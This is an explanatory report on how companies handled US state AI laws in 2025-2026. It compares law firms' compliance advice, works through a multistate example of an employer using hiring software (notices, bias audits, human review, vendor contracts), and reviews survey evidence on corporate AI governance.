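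This advice comes from client alerts, the short articles that law firms publish on their websites, so it shows what lawyers recommended but not what clients did. Alerts also help firms sell compliance work. Baker Botts' *Colorado AI Act Implementation Delayed*, for example, closes with an offer to help design or audit a client's AI compliance program. But not all of the advice favored more spending. *Lawmakers Tee Up Colorado AI Act for Scaling Back in Upcoming Legislative Session*, by Gordon and Argento, two lawyers at the employment law firm Littler, gave the clearest recommendation to wait, although they could have sold more work by recommending the opposite.

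### Keep complying until a court or Congress acts

Firms broadly agreed that Executive Order 14365 did not excuse companies from following state laws. Baker Botts' *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*, from January 2026, told clients to keep following those laws until courts ruled otherwise. Gunderson Dettmer's *2026 AI Laws Update* gave startups the same advice. That summer, Epstein Becker Green told businesses that multistate compliance was their "operating reality".

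A company using this strategy treats each state law as binding from its effective date until a court order or a new statute removes that company's duty to comply. It continues to comply despite a pending lawsuit or a missed federal deadline. For instance, xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota did not change the duties of any other maker of image tools.

Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (March 2026) argued that some form of AI regulation would survive and that rebuilding an abandoned compliance program could cost more than keeping it. This is a good reason to keep an existing program, but a weaker reason to start one for a law that legislators are still rewriting.

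The strategy is right for laws in force. It is less useful for a law that takes effect in ten months, because it doesn't cover how early a company should spend money on compliance. Epstein Becker Green overstated the work when it told companies to account for "50 different regulatory frameworks", since a landlord with buildings in three states mostly needs to follow the laws of those three.

The money frontier developers spend on complying early is less likely to be wasted because, as Morrison Foerster pointed out, the three frontier laws already provide a way for compliance with a future federal standard to count toward state duties.

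### Build to the strictest state's rules

In January, Baker Botts told companies to identify the strictest state requirements that applied to them and build their programs around those, without waiting for legal challenges to finish. A landlord, for example, would find the strictest rule on each subject, such as notices or human review, and follow it in every state. The landlord would then need only one set of forms and one training course, and a new state law might require few changes.

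One weakness of following the strictest rule is that the state can drop it. Baker Botts cited Colorado's impact assessments as an example of work to begin early because they "take months to prepare". Four months later, Colorado passed a law that removed the requirement.

Giving everyone the rights that one state grants can also be expensive. Suppose a landlord rejects 20,000 applicants a year, including 1,000 in Colorado, 5% of those rejected ask for a human review, and each review costs $60. Reviews would cost $3,000 a year if the landlord offered them only in Colorado and $60,000 if it offered them everywhere. Offering them everywhere may still be worthwhile if running two systems costs more than the extra $57,000, but for many landlords it wouldn't be.

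A voluntary promise can also create legal risk. If a landlord tells applicants in a state with no AI law that a person will review their case on request, and nobody does, the state can treat the promise as deceptive. Some state requirements differ without one being stricter, such as California's opt-out and Colorado's explanation, so a landlord using one policy in every state would have to offer both to everyone.

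### Keep a common core and add state-specific parts

Several later alerts favored more flexible compliance programs. Chambers' *AI Governance in the States* (May 2026) predicted that a single legal strategy for every state would become harder to maintain. It recommended programs that could adapt to "overlapping but not identical obligations".

In *2026 AI Compliance*, an August alert from the law firm Hinshaw, Mulrow-Peattie and Eisenberg (2026) counted 13 states with chatbot laws. These laws all require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors and have safety protocols. Their definitions and details differ considerably, so the alert recommended a "high-level compliance approach" covering the states where a company operates.

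An operator could build the shared safeguards once and then add what individual states require. California's law requires break reminders every three hours for minors, according to Baker Botts. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) lists other differences between the states. California also requires annual reports on crisis referrals from 2027. Washington, Oregon, Georgia and Connecticut forbid manipulative techniques with users known to be minors, such as a chatbot feigning distress when a child tries to log off. Idaho's and Iowa's laws cover a broader class of chatbots than the other states' laws.

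The operator can choose which of these rules to apply nationally. It might send the annual report only to California but ban fake distress everywhere, since few companies would want to defend that feature in any state.

This approach fails if nobody updates the state-specific parts, and it requires a company to decide which parts to fund first. Benesch suggested ranking state requirements by how likely the federal government was to challenge them. That ranking could mislead a company, because a challenged law can remain in force. xAI challenged laws in California and Minnesota, with federal support in Minnesota, and companies still had to obey both. The likelihood that a court will block a law is a better guide.

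### The inventory and the risk assessment

In almost every version of their common advice, law firms told companies to start with an inventory of the AI systems they use. Baker Botts told companies to include "shadow AI" (tools employees use without permission) and to mark the systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, health care and finance. Epstein Becker Green suggested asking which states' laws apply to each system, what those laws require and when they take effect.

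The inventory may need to include software that the company does not call AI. In *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*, Argento, Gordon and Wang explain that the new Colorado law covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output. Employers have used many such tools for years. The law excludes calculators, spreadsheets that a person has to analyze, and tools that only summarize or organize information for human review.

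General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the Colorado law, but only if an acceptable use policy prohibits their use in consequential decisions and nobody has configured or marketed them for that purpose. A property manager who pastes applications into a chatbot and asks it to rank them may therefore bring it under the law without buying anything.

The next step is a risk assessment of whom a system could harm, how likely that is and what to do about it. California requires one for significant automated decisions, while Colorado will stop requiring its version once its new law replaces the old one. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, still recommended that employers keep testing their tools for bias. Discrimination law applies to those tools, so the advice holds even if a particular AI law doesn't survive. California's employment rules also make evidence of such testing relevant, and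 Connecticut's new law allows it to count in discrimination cases, according to Mulrow-Peattie and Eisenberg.

### The NIST framework and the defenses attached to it

Many firms suggested organizing this work around the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the federal standards agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups the work under four headings. A landlord that uses a tenant score might apply them like this:

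- **Govern:** Name a manager who is responsible for the score and can stop its use.
- **Map:** Record what the score is for, whom it affects and what data it uses.
- **Measure:** Test how well it predicts missed rent and how often it rejects people in different groups.
- **Manage:** Fix the problems, limit how staff use the score, or drop it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't set a pass mark, so two companies can both follow it and accept quite different levels of risk. In July 2024, NIST added a supplement for generative AI with just over 200 suggested actions. A small company would have to pick the few that matter to it.

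Some state laws give companies a legal reason to follow the framework. Baker Botts told clients in January that compliance with it "provides an affirmative defense" in Texas, meaning that a company could defeat a claim by proving it had complied. The Texas act is narrower, because the framework helps only a company that finds the violation through its own internal review. A landlord that first learns of a violation from the attorney general would have to rely on the cure period instead.

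In Colorado the framework has lost most of its legal value. In September 2025 Baker Botts advised companies to arrange their documents so that courts would presume they had used reasonable care. The 2026 law drops that presumption, according to a June article on Mondaq. It also replaces the old law's defenses with a 60-day cure period, according to Ogletree Deakins.

Baker McKenzie still recommended the framework in the spring, when Colorado's old law was on hold, saying that companies needed lawful and responsible governance that could adapt as rules changed around the world. That is a stronger reason to use the framework than a defense under any one state's law, because good records of what a system does and how the company tested it are also useful under California's rules, in an ordinary discrimination case, and probably under a federal standard.

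### Vendor contracts

A company that buys an AI tool usually has its own duties under state law, regardless of what its supplier promises. Epstein Becker Green warned that contracts that don't mention those duties leave serious gaps. The problem is worse for companies that license a chatbot, because they may have "limited visibility and control" over its design, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

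In January, Baker Botts advised companies to use contracts to decide who pays for AI errors and copyright claims, including through indemnities, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. Colorado's new law made part of that advice out of date by voiding terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination. Ogletree Deakins warned that employers who had expected their vendor to cover all discrimination claims were now exposed to liability.

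Under the new law, fault depends heavily on how the customer used the tool. Argento and colleagues explain that the developer is liable for discriminatory results if the customer used the tool as intended, documented or marketed, and that the customer is liable if it used the tool in some other way. For example, if a vendor sells a score for choosing tenants and a landlord uses it to decide whose lease to renew, the landlord would probably be at fault for any discrimination in renewals. The vendor could enforce an indemnity for that misuse, as long as it had given the landlord the documentation the law requires.

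The description of permitted uses is therefore one of the most important parts of the contract. Benesch also recommended terms on audits, documentation and cooperation with compliance work. For the landlord, useful terms would require the vendor to:

- describe the data behind the score and its known weaknesses;
- give notice before an update changes the results;
- supply the facts for a rejection notice well within Colorado's 30 days;
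- help fix a violation within the 60-day cure period.

A small landlord may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a large vendor. If it can't, it could buy insurance or choose a simpler product.

Contracts also extend state rules to companies that the laws do not cover. Gunderson Dettmer told startups that most of them would fall below the thresholds in the broad AI governance laws but would face similar requirements in customers' contracts. For example, a ten-person company selling software to a large California landlord might have to document its system to make the sale.

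### Records and legal privilege

Testing a tool creates records that a regulator or a rejected applicant may later demand. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice from its lawyer, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A landlord worried about bias in its tenant score might therefore ask its lawyer to commission the test and advise on the results.

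That arrangement protects the lawyer's advice better than the facts. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that privilege covers communications with a lawyer, not the underlying facts, so the landlord can't hide its rejection rates by emailing a spreadsheet to counsel. To use a test as a defense, a company generally has to disclose it, and may then lose the privilege for related documents too.

It makes sense for the landlord to keep two sets of records. One would contain what the landlord expects to show Colorado, such as software versions, notices and fixes, along with the kind of decisions about accuracy that Steptoe wanted companies to document. The other would contain the lawyer's analysis of whether the landlord had broken the law.

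Asking a public chatbot for legal advice is riskier. The New York ruling denied privilege for such exchanges, and Alston & Bird reports that a Delaware court quoted a chatbot conversation at length in its decision on a corporate acquisition. A federal court in Michigan protected one person's exchanges with a public AI tool, but she was representing herself, so the ruling is of little help to a company with lawyers.

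### Restrict a product in some states

A company can also avoid a state's law by switching off a product or feature there. No known alert from these firms recommended this, although xAI changed Grok in Minnesota. Argento and colleagues came closest, writing that an automated hiring tool may often not be worth its cost if the employer must also set up human reviews.

Restriction works best for a minor feature of an online service. If an image tool earns $20,000 a year in a state and compliance there would cost $50,000, switching it off in that state is cheaper. Restriction becomes less attractive as more states pass similar laws, because the company loses revenue in each state when one set of safeguards might satisfy most of the laws.

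Avoiding a state's AI law is harder for a business tied to a place. A landlord can't move its Denver apartments out of Colorado, though it can stop using a tenant score there. A company trying to avoid the law also has to know whom it protects, and the firms disagreed about this. Argento and colleagues told employers that Colorado's new law does not apply to applicants who live outside the state, while Ogletree Deakins told them that it does if the job is in Colorado.

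The law's text supports Ogletree Deakins because it covers anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. An employer that turned off its screening tool only for applicants with Colorado addresses would still have to give notices to a Texan applying for a job in Denver.

### Delay costly steps until a set event

The last strategy is to do the cheap work now and postpone the expensive work until a specific event, such as a bill being signed or final rules being published. Gordon and Argento recommended this in August 2025, after Colorado postponed its 2024 law to June 30, 2026. Every amending bill proposed at the special session would have cut the law back substantially, so they thought an overhaul was likely and suggested a "wait-and-see" approach. Employers who wanted to act sooner could list their tools, check new ones before buying them and consider how open to be about using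 them.

Baker Botts responded to the same delay by telling clients to use the extra five months to draft policies and impact assessment templates and test them before the new deadline. Both firms recommended an inventory, but they disagreed about the costly steps.

The firms' advice still differed after the court paused enforcement of the Colorado AI Act in April 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) called the pause "meaningful breathing room" for companies that had been building compliance programs. Baker McKenzie warned that the pause might be short-lived, and an article on American Legal Blogger told employers not to treat it as a reason to "deprioritize AI governance".

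Gordon and Argento were right about Colorado, but only narrowly, because legislators passed the replacement bill one day before their session ended. If the bill had failed, a company that had waited would have had about seven weeks to prepare impact assessments that Baker Botts thought would take months. The court order would have protected the company from the attorney general, but nobody could have counted on that order in August 2025.

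After Colorado's governor signed the new law, law firms began to give similar advice. Law and the Workplace's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) told employers to shift their planning to the new duties. *Avoiding a Red Card in Colorado* (Baumann, Fitzgerald et al., 2026), a July alert from Holland & Knight, urged them to start updating their policies, technology and records.

Seyfarth told companies to watch Colorado's rulemaking because the rules would define key terms. But those rules are due by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin, so a company that waits for the final version could start too late. It also needs a date to begin work even if the rules aren't final. For example, a landlord that needs three months to set up notices and human reviews should have started by October 1, using the draft rules and leaving room for changes.

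Companies also have to check when they must comply with a rule, which can be later than the date it takes effect. California's rules on automated decisions took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to meet the requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States* (2026).

### Other disagreements, and some mistakes

Firms also disagreed about where state law was heading. Epstein Becker Green saw a second generation of employment laws that went beyond disclosure to require audits, reports and proof that a system does not discriminate. Alston & Bird expected states to rely mainly on transparency and thought they might be moving away from broad AI laws. Colorado's replacement law and Connecticut's notice rules fit Alston & Bird's view better. A company that accepts that view would spend less on elaborate audit programs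 and more on clear notices.

Lawyers also read the "commercially reasonable" exception to Colorado's right to human review differently. Argento and colleagues suggested that an employer might have a reasonable argument for refusing human review if a parallel review process would cost more than the tool was worth. Relying on that argument seems risky, because the state could answer that an employer that can't afford reviews can stop using the tool. Ogletree Deakins told employers to check whether their reviewers had enough training, information and authority, and expected the attorney general to address the exception in his rules.

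Alerts also contained errors. Alston & Bird told readers in June that New York's RAISE Act had taken effect on March 19, 2026, but its duties begin on January 1, 2027. Gunderson Dettmer put the maximum penalty under the Texas act at $10,000 per violation, but the act allows up to $200,000. In April, Benesch described a 2023 order by President Biden as part of the backbone of current federal policy, although Trump had revoked it on his first day back in office. A company should check the statute before basing a spending decision on an alert.

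### What complying early and waiting might cost

A simple formula helps compare the two choices for a law that has not yet taken effect. It should include only the work specific to that law, since a company will need its inventory and basic records anyway.

- Cost of complying now = S
- Expected cost of waiting = p × (S + R + q × L)

S is the cost of the work, p is the chance that the law takes effect in its current form, R is the extra cost of rushing the work, q is the chance that someone enforces the law before the company catches up, and L is what the company would lose if that happened.

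The table applies the formula to two laws as a company might have seen them in the autumn of 2025. The figures are invented for illustration, except that the losses assume penalties of $20,000 per violation in Colorado and damages of $1,000 per violation under California's chatbot law.

| | Colorado's 2024 law | California's chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work (S) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
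| Extra cost of rushing (R) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance the law takes effect unchanged (p) | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of enforcement before the company catches up (q) | 5% | 10% |
| Loss if that happens (L) | $200,000 (10 violations) | $2 million (2,000 users) |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **$75,000** | **$323,000** |
| **Cost of complying now** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |

On these numbers, waiting was the better choice in Colorado but a very bad one in California. Complying early is the better choice if the chance that the law survives is higher than S ÷ (S + R + q × L). That threshold is about 67% for the Colorado law but only 29% for the California one, where users can sue and the possible losses are much larger.

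Companies that prepared early for Colorado's original AI law could lose part of what they spent when the state replaced it. Suppose that by the spring of 2026 a landlord had spent $60,000 on an inventory, notices, explanations and human reviews, and $100,000 on impact assessments, a risk program and website statements. The new law still requires most of the first group but none of the second. The landlord might reuse some of the assessments in California or as evidence in a discrimination case, so it would have lost less than $100,000. A landlord that had waited would have saved that money. Formally, it still had the old law's duties from June 30, but the court order barred the attorney general from penalizing it.

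California's chatbot and frontier laws, the Texas act and an Illinois law on AI in employment all took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026, less than a month after Trump signed his order. A company that had delayed compliance in the hope of federal preemption would have had to rush or break the law.

The answer depends heavily on the guesses. If Colorado had counted a violation for each of 1,000 applicants, the possible loss would have been $20 million and the expected cost of waiting $570,000. Few companies can estimate these probabilities well, so trying several values is more useful than trusting one result.

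The formula can help a company decide when to start preparing, but not whether to obey a law already in force. In a state with a cure period, a violation may appear to cost almost nothing, but the company would still be breaking the law, and in Colorado it can lose the chance to cure if it knowingly violated the law. The formula also ignores the harm to a tenant who never learns why software rejected her.

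The calculation is slightly different for Loeb & Loeb's point about abandoned programs. If a program costs $3,000 a month to run and $40,000 to restart, pausing it for eight months saves $24,000, so the pause pays off only if the company thinks the chance of having to restart is below 60%.

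## What would one compliance programme look like for an employer in several states?

An employer that ranks job applicants with software in Illinois, California, Colorado, Texas and New York City could run most of its compliance as one programme, with the same core notice, record-keeping rule and vendor contract everywhere. A few duties would apply only locally, such as New York City's published bias audit and Colorado's explanations to rejected applicants. Testing for discrimination would be the hardest part, because no single test shows that the software is lawful in all five places.

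Suppose a furniture retailer with 2,000 employees gets 12,000 applications a year for 400 jobs, including 3,000 in California and 1,500 in Colorado. It buys software that scores each application and ranks the applicants for each job. Recruiters open only the top fifth, and everyone else gets a rejection email. The software scores work history, skills and commute length, which it estimates from zip codes. It also comes with an optional timed puzzle game.

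### What each place requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, usually called HB 3773, bans AI in hiring that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", even if the employer didn't mean to discriminate. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait, and requires employers to give notice that they use AI. The act took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to businesses with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks a year.

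The Illinois act is less clear about who must get notice. It requires notice to "an employee", which it defines to cover paid workers and would-be apprentices, without mentioning ordinary job applicants. But the notice duty expressly extends to recruitment and hiring, where most of the people affected are applicants, so the retailer should notify applicants too.

Illinois proposed rules on these notices in May 2026 but soon withdrew them temporarily. The duty to give notice remained, as Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) pointed out. An earlier draft, summarized by Ogletree Deakins, would have required notices to give the product's name, its purpose, the data it collects, the jobs and decisions it affects, and a contact for questions. That list is a sensible template, though it is not binding.

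California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights rules, in force since October 1, 2025, ban automated hiring systems that discriminate. They do not require bias testing, but whether an employer has tested counts as evidence in a discrimination case, according to Ward's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) adds that the quality, scope and recency of the tests matter too.

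Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The council also warned that a test or game that draws out information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. The retailer has little need for the puzzle game and should not use it.

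California's privacy rules on automated decisions will also apply to the employer from January 1, 2027, because nobody opens the applications that the software ranks below the top fifth. The rules require employers to offer an opt-out or an appeal, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job and that work without unlawful discrimination. A score that includes commuting time probably doesn't qualify.

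Colorado's law also applies from January 1, 2027. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) lists ranking applicants and scoring résumés among the uses it may cover. In October, Crenshaw was still asking the state to narrow a draft presumption about when software "materially influences" a decision. The retailer doesn't need to wait for the state's decision, because its ranking determines which applications recruiters read.

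If the retailer hires 50 of its 1,500 Colorado applicants, it will owe about 1,450 explanations a year, each within 30 days of the rejection. On request, it must also name the software, its version and its developer, as far as the vendor has supplied those facts. The state's August draft set detailed standards for these explanations and for human review, according to Byte Back (2026), so the retailer should keep its template easy to change.

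The Texas AI act adds almost nothing to this list because it bans discriminatory AI only when the discrimination is intentional. But the retailer could still face a claim over unintended discrimination, because the Texas Labor Code allows disparate-impact claims against employers.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws that requires a bias audit. Under the New York City Administrative Code's *Requirements for automated employment decision tools*, an employer needs an audit no more than a year old and must publish a summary before using the tool. At least ten business days before use, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. If an applicant asks in writing, the employer has 30 days to disclose what data the tool uses, where the data comes from and how long the employer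 keeps it, unless its website already discloses this.

The city's law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. The retailer relies on the ranking alone when it rejects the bottom four-fifths.

| Place | Notice to applicants | Bias testing | Human review or appeal | Records | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
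| Illinois | Yes, but no final rules on content | Not required | Not required | No AI-specific period | January 1, 2026 |
| California, civil rights rules | Not required | Not required, but counts as evidence | Not required | Four years | October 1, 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Detailed, by the time it collects the data | Risk assessment | Opt-out or appeal, with a hiring exception | Separate rule for risk assessments | January 1, 2027 |
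| Colorado | Short notice, then an explanation after rejection | Not required | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable | Three years | January 1, 2027 |
| Texas AI act | Not required | Not required | Not required | No set period | January 1, 2026 |
| New York City | Ten business days ahead | Independent audit every year | Must explain how to request an alternative, but need not offer one | Audit summary online until six months after last use | City rule effective July 5, 2023 |

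### How the city's audit works

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which software selects 52% of white applicants, the highest rate of any racial group, and 44% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 44 ÷ 52, or about 0.84. The auditor repeats this for sex and for combinations of sex and race, such as Hispanic women.

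For software that scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In another of the city's examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above it, which gives women a ratio of 0.82. Asian women in the same example have a ratio of 0.33, but there are just 12 of them.

The city's rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that 0.33 and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144. But publishing it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under another law.

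Neither the employer nor the vendor can do the audit itself, because the auditor must not work for either or have a financial interest in either. Several employers can share one audit. Before it first uses the software, the retailer can rely on an audit of other employers' data. At the next annual audit, it can rely on pooled data only if it has given the auditor its own data.

### Building the combined program

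The retailer lists its hiring tools and records what each one produces, where it uses the tool, and whether anyone can be rejected without a person reading the application. Besides the ranking software, it finds a program that transcribes interviews. New York City excludes tools that only transcribe or translate, and Colorado excludes those that only organize information for human review. If an update makes the program rate candidates' answers, the retailer will have to check again whether these exclusions apply.

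**Choose the strictest workable rule for each duty.** New York City's ten-business-day wait is workable everywhere if the retailer can hire a little more slowly. If it posts a job with the notice on Monday, January 11, 2027, it can start ranking on January 26, allowing for the public holiday on January 18. The core of the notice might read:

"We use software to score and rank applications for this job. It compares your work history and skills with the job description. Recruiters usually open only the highest-ranked applications."

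The retailer would add the product's name, the qualifications for the job, details of the data, a contact, and instructions for requesting an accommodation. The notice doesn't mention commuting because the retailer has removed that feature in every state. Dropping zip codes from the score avoids an argument over whether they stand in for race, although Illinois does not ban every use of them. Dropping them also helps the retailer qualify for California's hiring exception.

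Offering human review on request is less attractive nationwide. If 5% of the roughly 4,350 rejected applicants in California and Colorado ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the retailer will spend about 110 hours a year on them. Offering reviews everywhere would take about 290 hours. The retailer offers them only in those two states. It includes California, even though the hiring exception might apply there, because it needs trained reviewers for Colorado anyway.

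Recruiters could instead read every application before rejecting anyone. At three minutes each, that would take 600 hours a year. If the recruiters used real judgment, this would probably take the retailer outside California's privacy rules on automated decisions, though not outside Colorado's law. It might also take the retailer outside New York City's law if the ranking counted for less than some other factor.

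**Some documents stay local.** The retailer sends the 30-day explanation only to applicants Colorado protects, including people elsewhere who apply for Colorado jobs. California applicants get a supplement on their privacy rights. The retailer can post the audit summary on its national careers page, although only New York City requires it. The retailer needs no separate documents for Illinois or Texas for now.

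**Write the vendor terms.** In addition to giving notice of updates and supplying the facts for Colorado's explanations, the vendor should agree to:

- give the independent auditor the retailer's data every year;
- keep commuting data and the puzzle game switched off;
- log which version scored each applicant and hand over the logs if the contract ends;
- let the retailer turn off the ranking in one state without ending the whole contract.

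The contract should also describe how the retailer uses the software. If the vendor's documents present the ranking as an aid to recruiters who read every application, rejecting four-fifths of applications unread may fall outside the documented use, which could leave the retailer with the liability in a Colorado discrimination case. The vendor may have its own reasons to cooperate in California, where it could be directly liable, according to *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems* (Roberts, 2025).

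### A rule that works everywhere, and one that doesn't

One nationwide rule is enough for applicant records. If the retailer rejects someone on March 1, 2027, Colorado requires it to keep the relevant records until March 1, 2030, and California requires four years, until March 1, 2031. The retailer can apply California's longer period to every applicant and keep records beyond it if a claim is pending. Storage is cheap, and neither Illinois nor the Texas AI act requires earlier deletion of ordinary application records.

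Software that passes New York City's audit may still be unlawful elsewhere. Suppose that before the retailer removes the commuting feature, an audit of applicants from all five places finds that 52% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants score above the median, a reassuring ratio of 0.90. But in Illinois, recruiters open applications from 22% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.64. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

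The audit missed the problem partly because it combined the results from all five places. It also measured who reached the top half, while recruiters read only the top fifth. It would not have tested for age or disability discrimination, although Illinois and California ban both. The retailer therefore needs its own tests for each state, using the cutoff its recruiters use and including age where it has the data.

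Even then, the employer can't be certain that it complies with Illinois law. The new AI provision doesn't specify how large a disparity must be to count as discrimination, or whether an employer can defend one by showing that the criterion is necessary for the job. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* suggested that state rules might define discrimination by algorithms, but the rules that the state proposed and then withdrew dealt with notices.

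### Why the federal retreat did not end the risk

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told agencies to give them low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles federal job discrimination complaints, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

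Neither step changed the statute. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. An applicant must still complain to the EEOC first, but has 90 days to sue once the agency closes the complaint and issues a right-to-sue notice. If the employer's software caused a disparity, the employer must then show that the software's criterion is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose if it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would have caused less disparity.

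People can also still bring claims under state law. SHRM notes that in Illinois they can file a charge with the state or sue in state court. Trump's order asked the Justice Department to consider whether federal law preempts state rules on disparate impact. Preemption would be difficult to argue, because Title VII expressly preserves state and local discrimination laws unless they require or permit something Title VII forbids.

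The retailer is thus less likely to face a federal investigation over the 0.64 ratio, but it still has good reason to correct the ratio and should do so by removing the commuting score for everyone. Adding points for Black applicants would be much riskier, because Title VII has banned adjusting employment test scores by race since 1991, and the Trump administration has prioritized enforcement against preferences for minority applicants.

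### If a court blocked Colorado's law

Suppose a federal judge bars Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the state's AI law against the retailer. If the order protected only another company, the retailer would not have to change anything.

| Step in the program | After the order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before ranking | Stays | New York City, Illinois and California's privacy rules |
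| Four-year records | Stay | California's civil rights rules |
| Annual audit | Stays | New York City |
| Extra bias tests | Stay | Discrimination law in every state, though none requires these tests |
| Human review in California | Stays | California's privacy rules, unless the hiring exception applies |
| Human review in Colorado | Can stop | Only the blocked law required it |
| 30-day explanation | Can stop | Only the blocked law required it |
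| Colorado limits on vendor indemnities | Stay in the contract | The order restrains the attorney general, not courts in private disputes |

The retailer would avoid about 1,450 explanations and 36 hours of reviews a year. It would have to delete the offer of human review from its Colorado notices before it stopped providing reviews, or applicants could accuse it of deceiving them.

Colorado's rule on indemnities is easy to overlook because it matters only when the retailer and its vendor dispute who pays a rejected applicant. A judge in that dispute could still apply the rule, because the attorney general would not be a party, so the retailer should not go back to an old contract that made the vendor cover everything.

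An order against New York City's law would save more work. The retailer could drop the independent auditor, the published ratios and the ten-day wait, since none of the four states requires them for this software. It would still need its own bias tests, because a rejected applicant in Chicago or Los Angeles could sue over the ranking.

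## What is known about what companies did?

By early 2026 most of the large employers that answered surveys had a written policy on AI, but having a policy doesn't show whether they obeyed any particular state AI law. The best direct check, now a few years old, found that very few employers posted the documents required by New York City's hiring law. Companies' efforts to change the laws are easier to trace because the companies usually announced them.

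### What employers told Littler

In March 2026, the employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed 303 executives, in-house lawyers and human resources professionals online and asked which measures their organizations had adopted to govern AI. Respondents could choose as many as applied.

| Measure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Formal policy on using AI at work | 68% |
| Review or approval process for AI tools or uses | 55% |
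| Limits on what information staff can enter | 54% |
| Committee responsible for AI oversight | 45% |
| Procedures for checking outside AI vendors | 45% |
| Training on approved tools | 43% |
| Limits on AI for certain functions or decisions | 41% |
| Training on legal, compliance or ethical risks | About 25% |
| None | 13% |

In Littler's 2025 survey, 38% of respondents had a specific policy on employees' use of AI and another 13% had guidelines. The increase is large even if the guidelines are counted as policies, but state law may not explain much of it. Many companies probably wrote policies because their staff had started pasting customer data into chatbots.

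These measures are all general, so the furniture retailer from the earlier example could have a policy, a committee and a training course and still fail to tell applicants in Illinois that software ranks them.

The survey does show that some employers skipped a basic precaution. Among respondents, 54% used AI in human resources but only 45% had procedures for checking AI vendors, so at least 9%, or about 27 organizations, used it without such procedures. The real number could be much higher, though a few of these organizations may have built their own tools and so had no vendor to check.

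When Littler asked respondents which kinds of AI-related litigation concerned them, 79% picked at least one, and 43% picked state or local AI laws. But only 32% picked AI when asked about employment litigation in general, so the 79% figure alone overstates employers' concern. The 32% was twice the share in 2025, but far below the 67% who were worried about requests for workplace accommodations.

In the March survey, 84% of employers expected changes in AI policy or regulation to affect their business within a year. In a separate survey that Littler published in February, only 30% said such changes had affected them in the past year. In the February survey, 89% reported some effect from new state and local rules, but Littler attributed this mainly to rules on paid leave, pay and data privacy.

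The 84% also doesn't show how employers expected the law to change. A company that thought Congress would override the state laws would have given the same answer as one preparing for Colorado's.

### Who answers these surveys

If Littler had drawn its 303 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 68% would be about five percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 303) ≈ 0.053

That formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between the people who choose to answer and those who don't, which are likely here. Lawyers made up 62% of the respondents, and a company with its own lawyer is more likely to have an AI policy than one without. A manager who has never thought about AI law has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Littler gives no response rate, so readers can't tell how many people declined.

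Only 5% of the survey's respondents worked for organizations with 100 or fewer employees, while 41% worked for ones with more than 10,000. Most American employers are small, so the survey is weak evidence of what a typical landlord or restaurant did.

A larger survey has similar problems. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, asked 950 senior leaders in the United States about AI governance. According to Shadow AI Watch, 78% of them lacked confidence that they could pass an AI governance audit within 90 days. The larger sample makes the figure more precise, but it still measures leaders' confidence rather than what their companies did. A landlord might doubt that it could pass a demanding audit and still send every notice Colorado requires. Both firms also sell help with the shortcomings they found, which is a reason to look closely at their questions, though it doesn't make the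 findings wrong.

### One framework for every state

Large companies may have paid less attention to individual state laws than the client alerts assumed. Bryan McGowan, who leads AI governance work at the advisory firm KPMG, said most large companies build their programs around international standards instead of tailoring them to each state. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) names two of the standards he meant, the NIST framework and ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against). McGowan gave no count, and KPMG advises its clients to work this way, so his view may reflect the companies he sees.

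If McGowan is right, the threat of preemption probably changed these programs very little, because they never depended on one state's statute. KPMG itself had not significantly altered the framework it introduced in 2023, although governments had proposed thousands of regulatory changes since then. But a company with only a general framework would still need a way to send rejected applicants in Colorado an explanation within 30 days.

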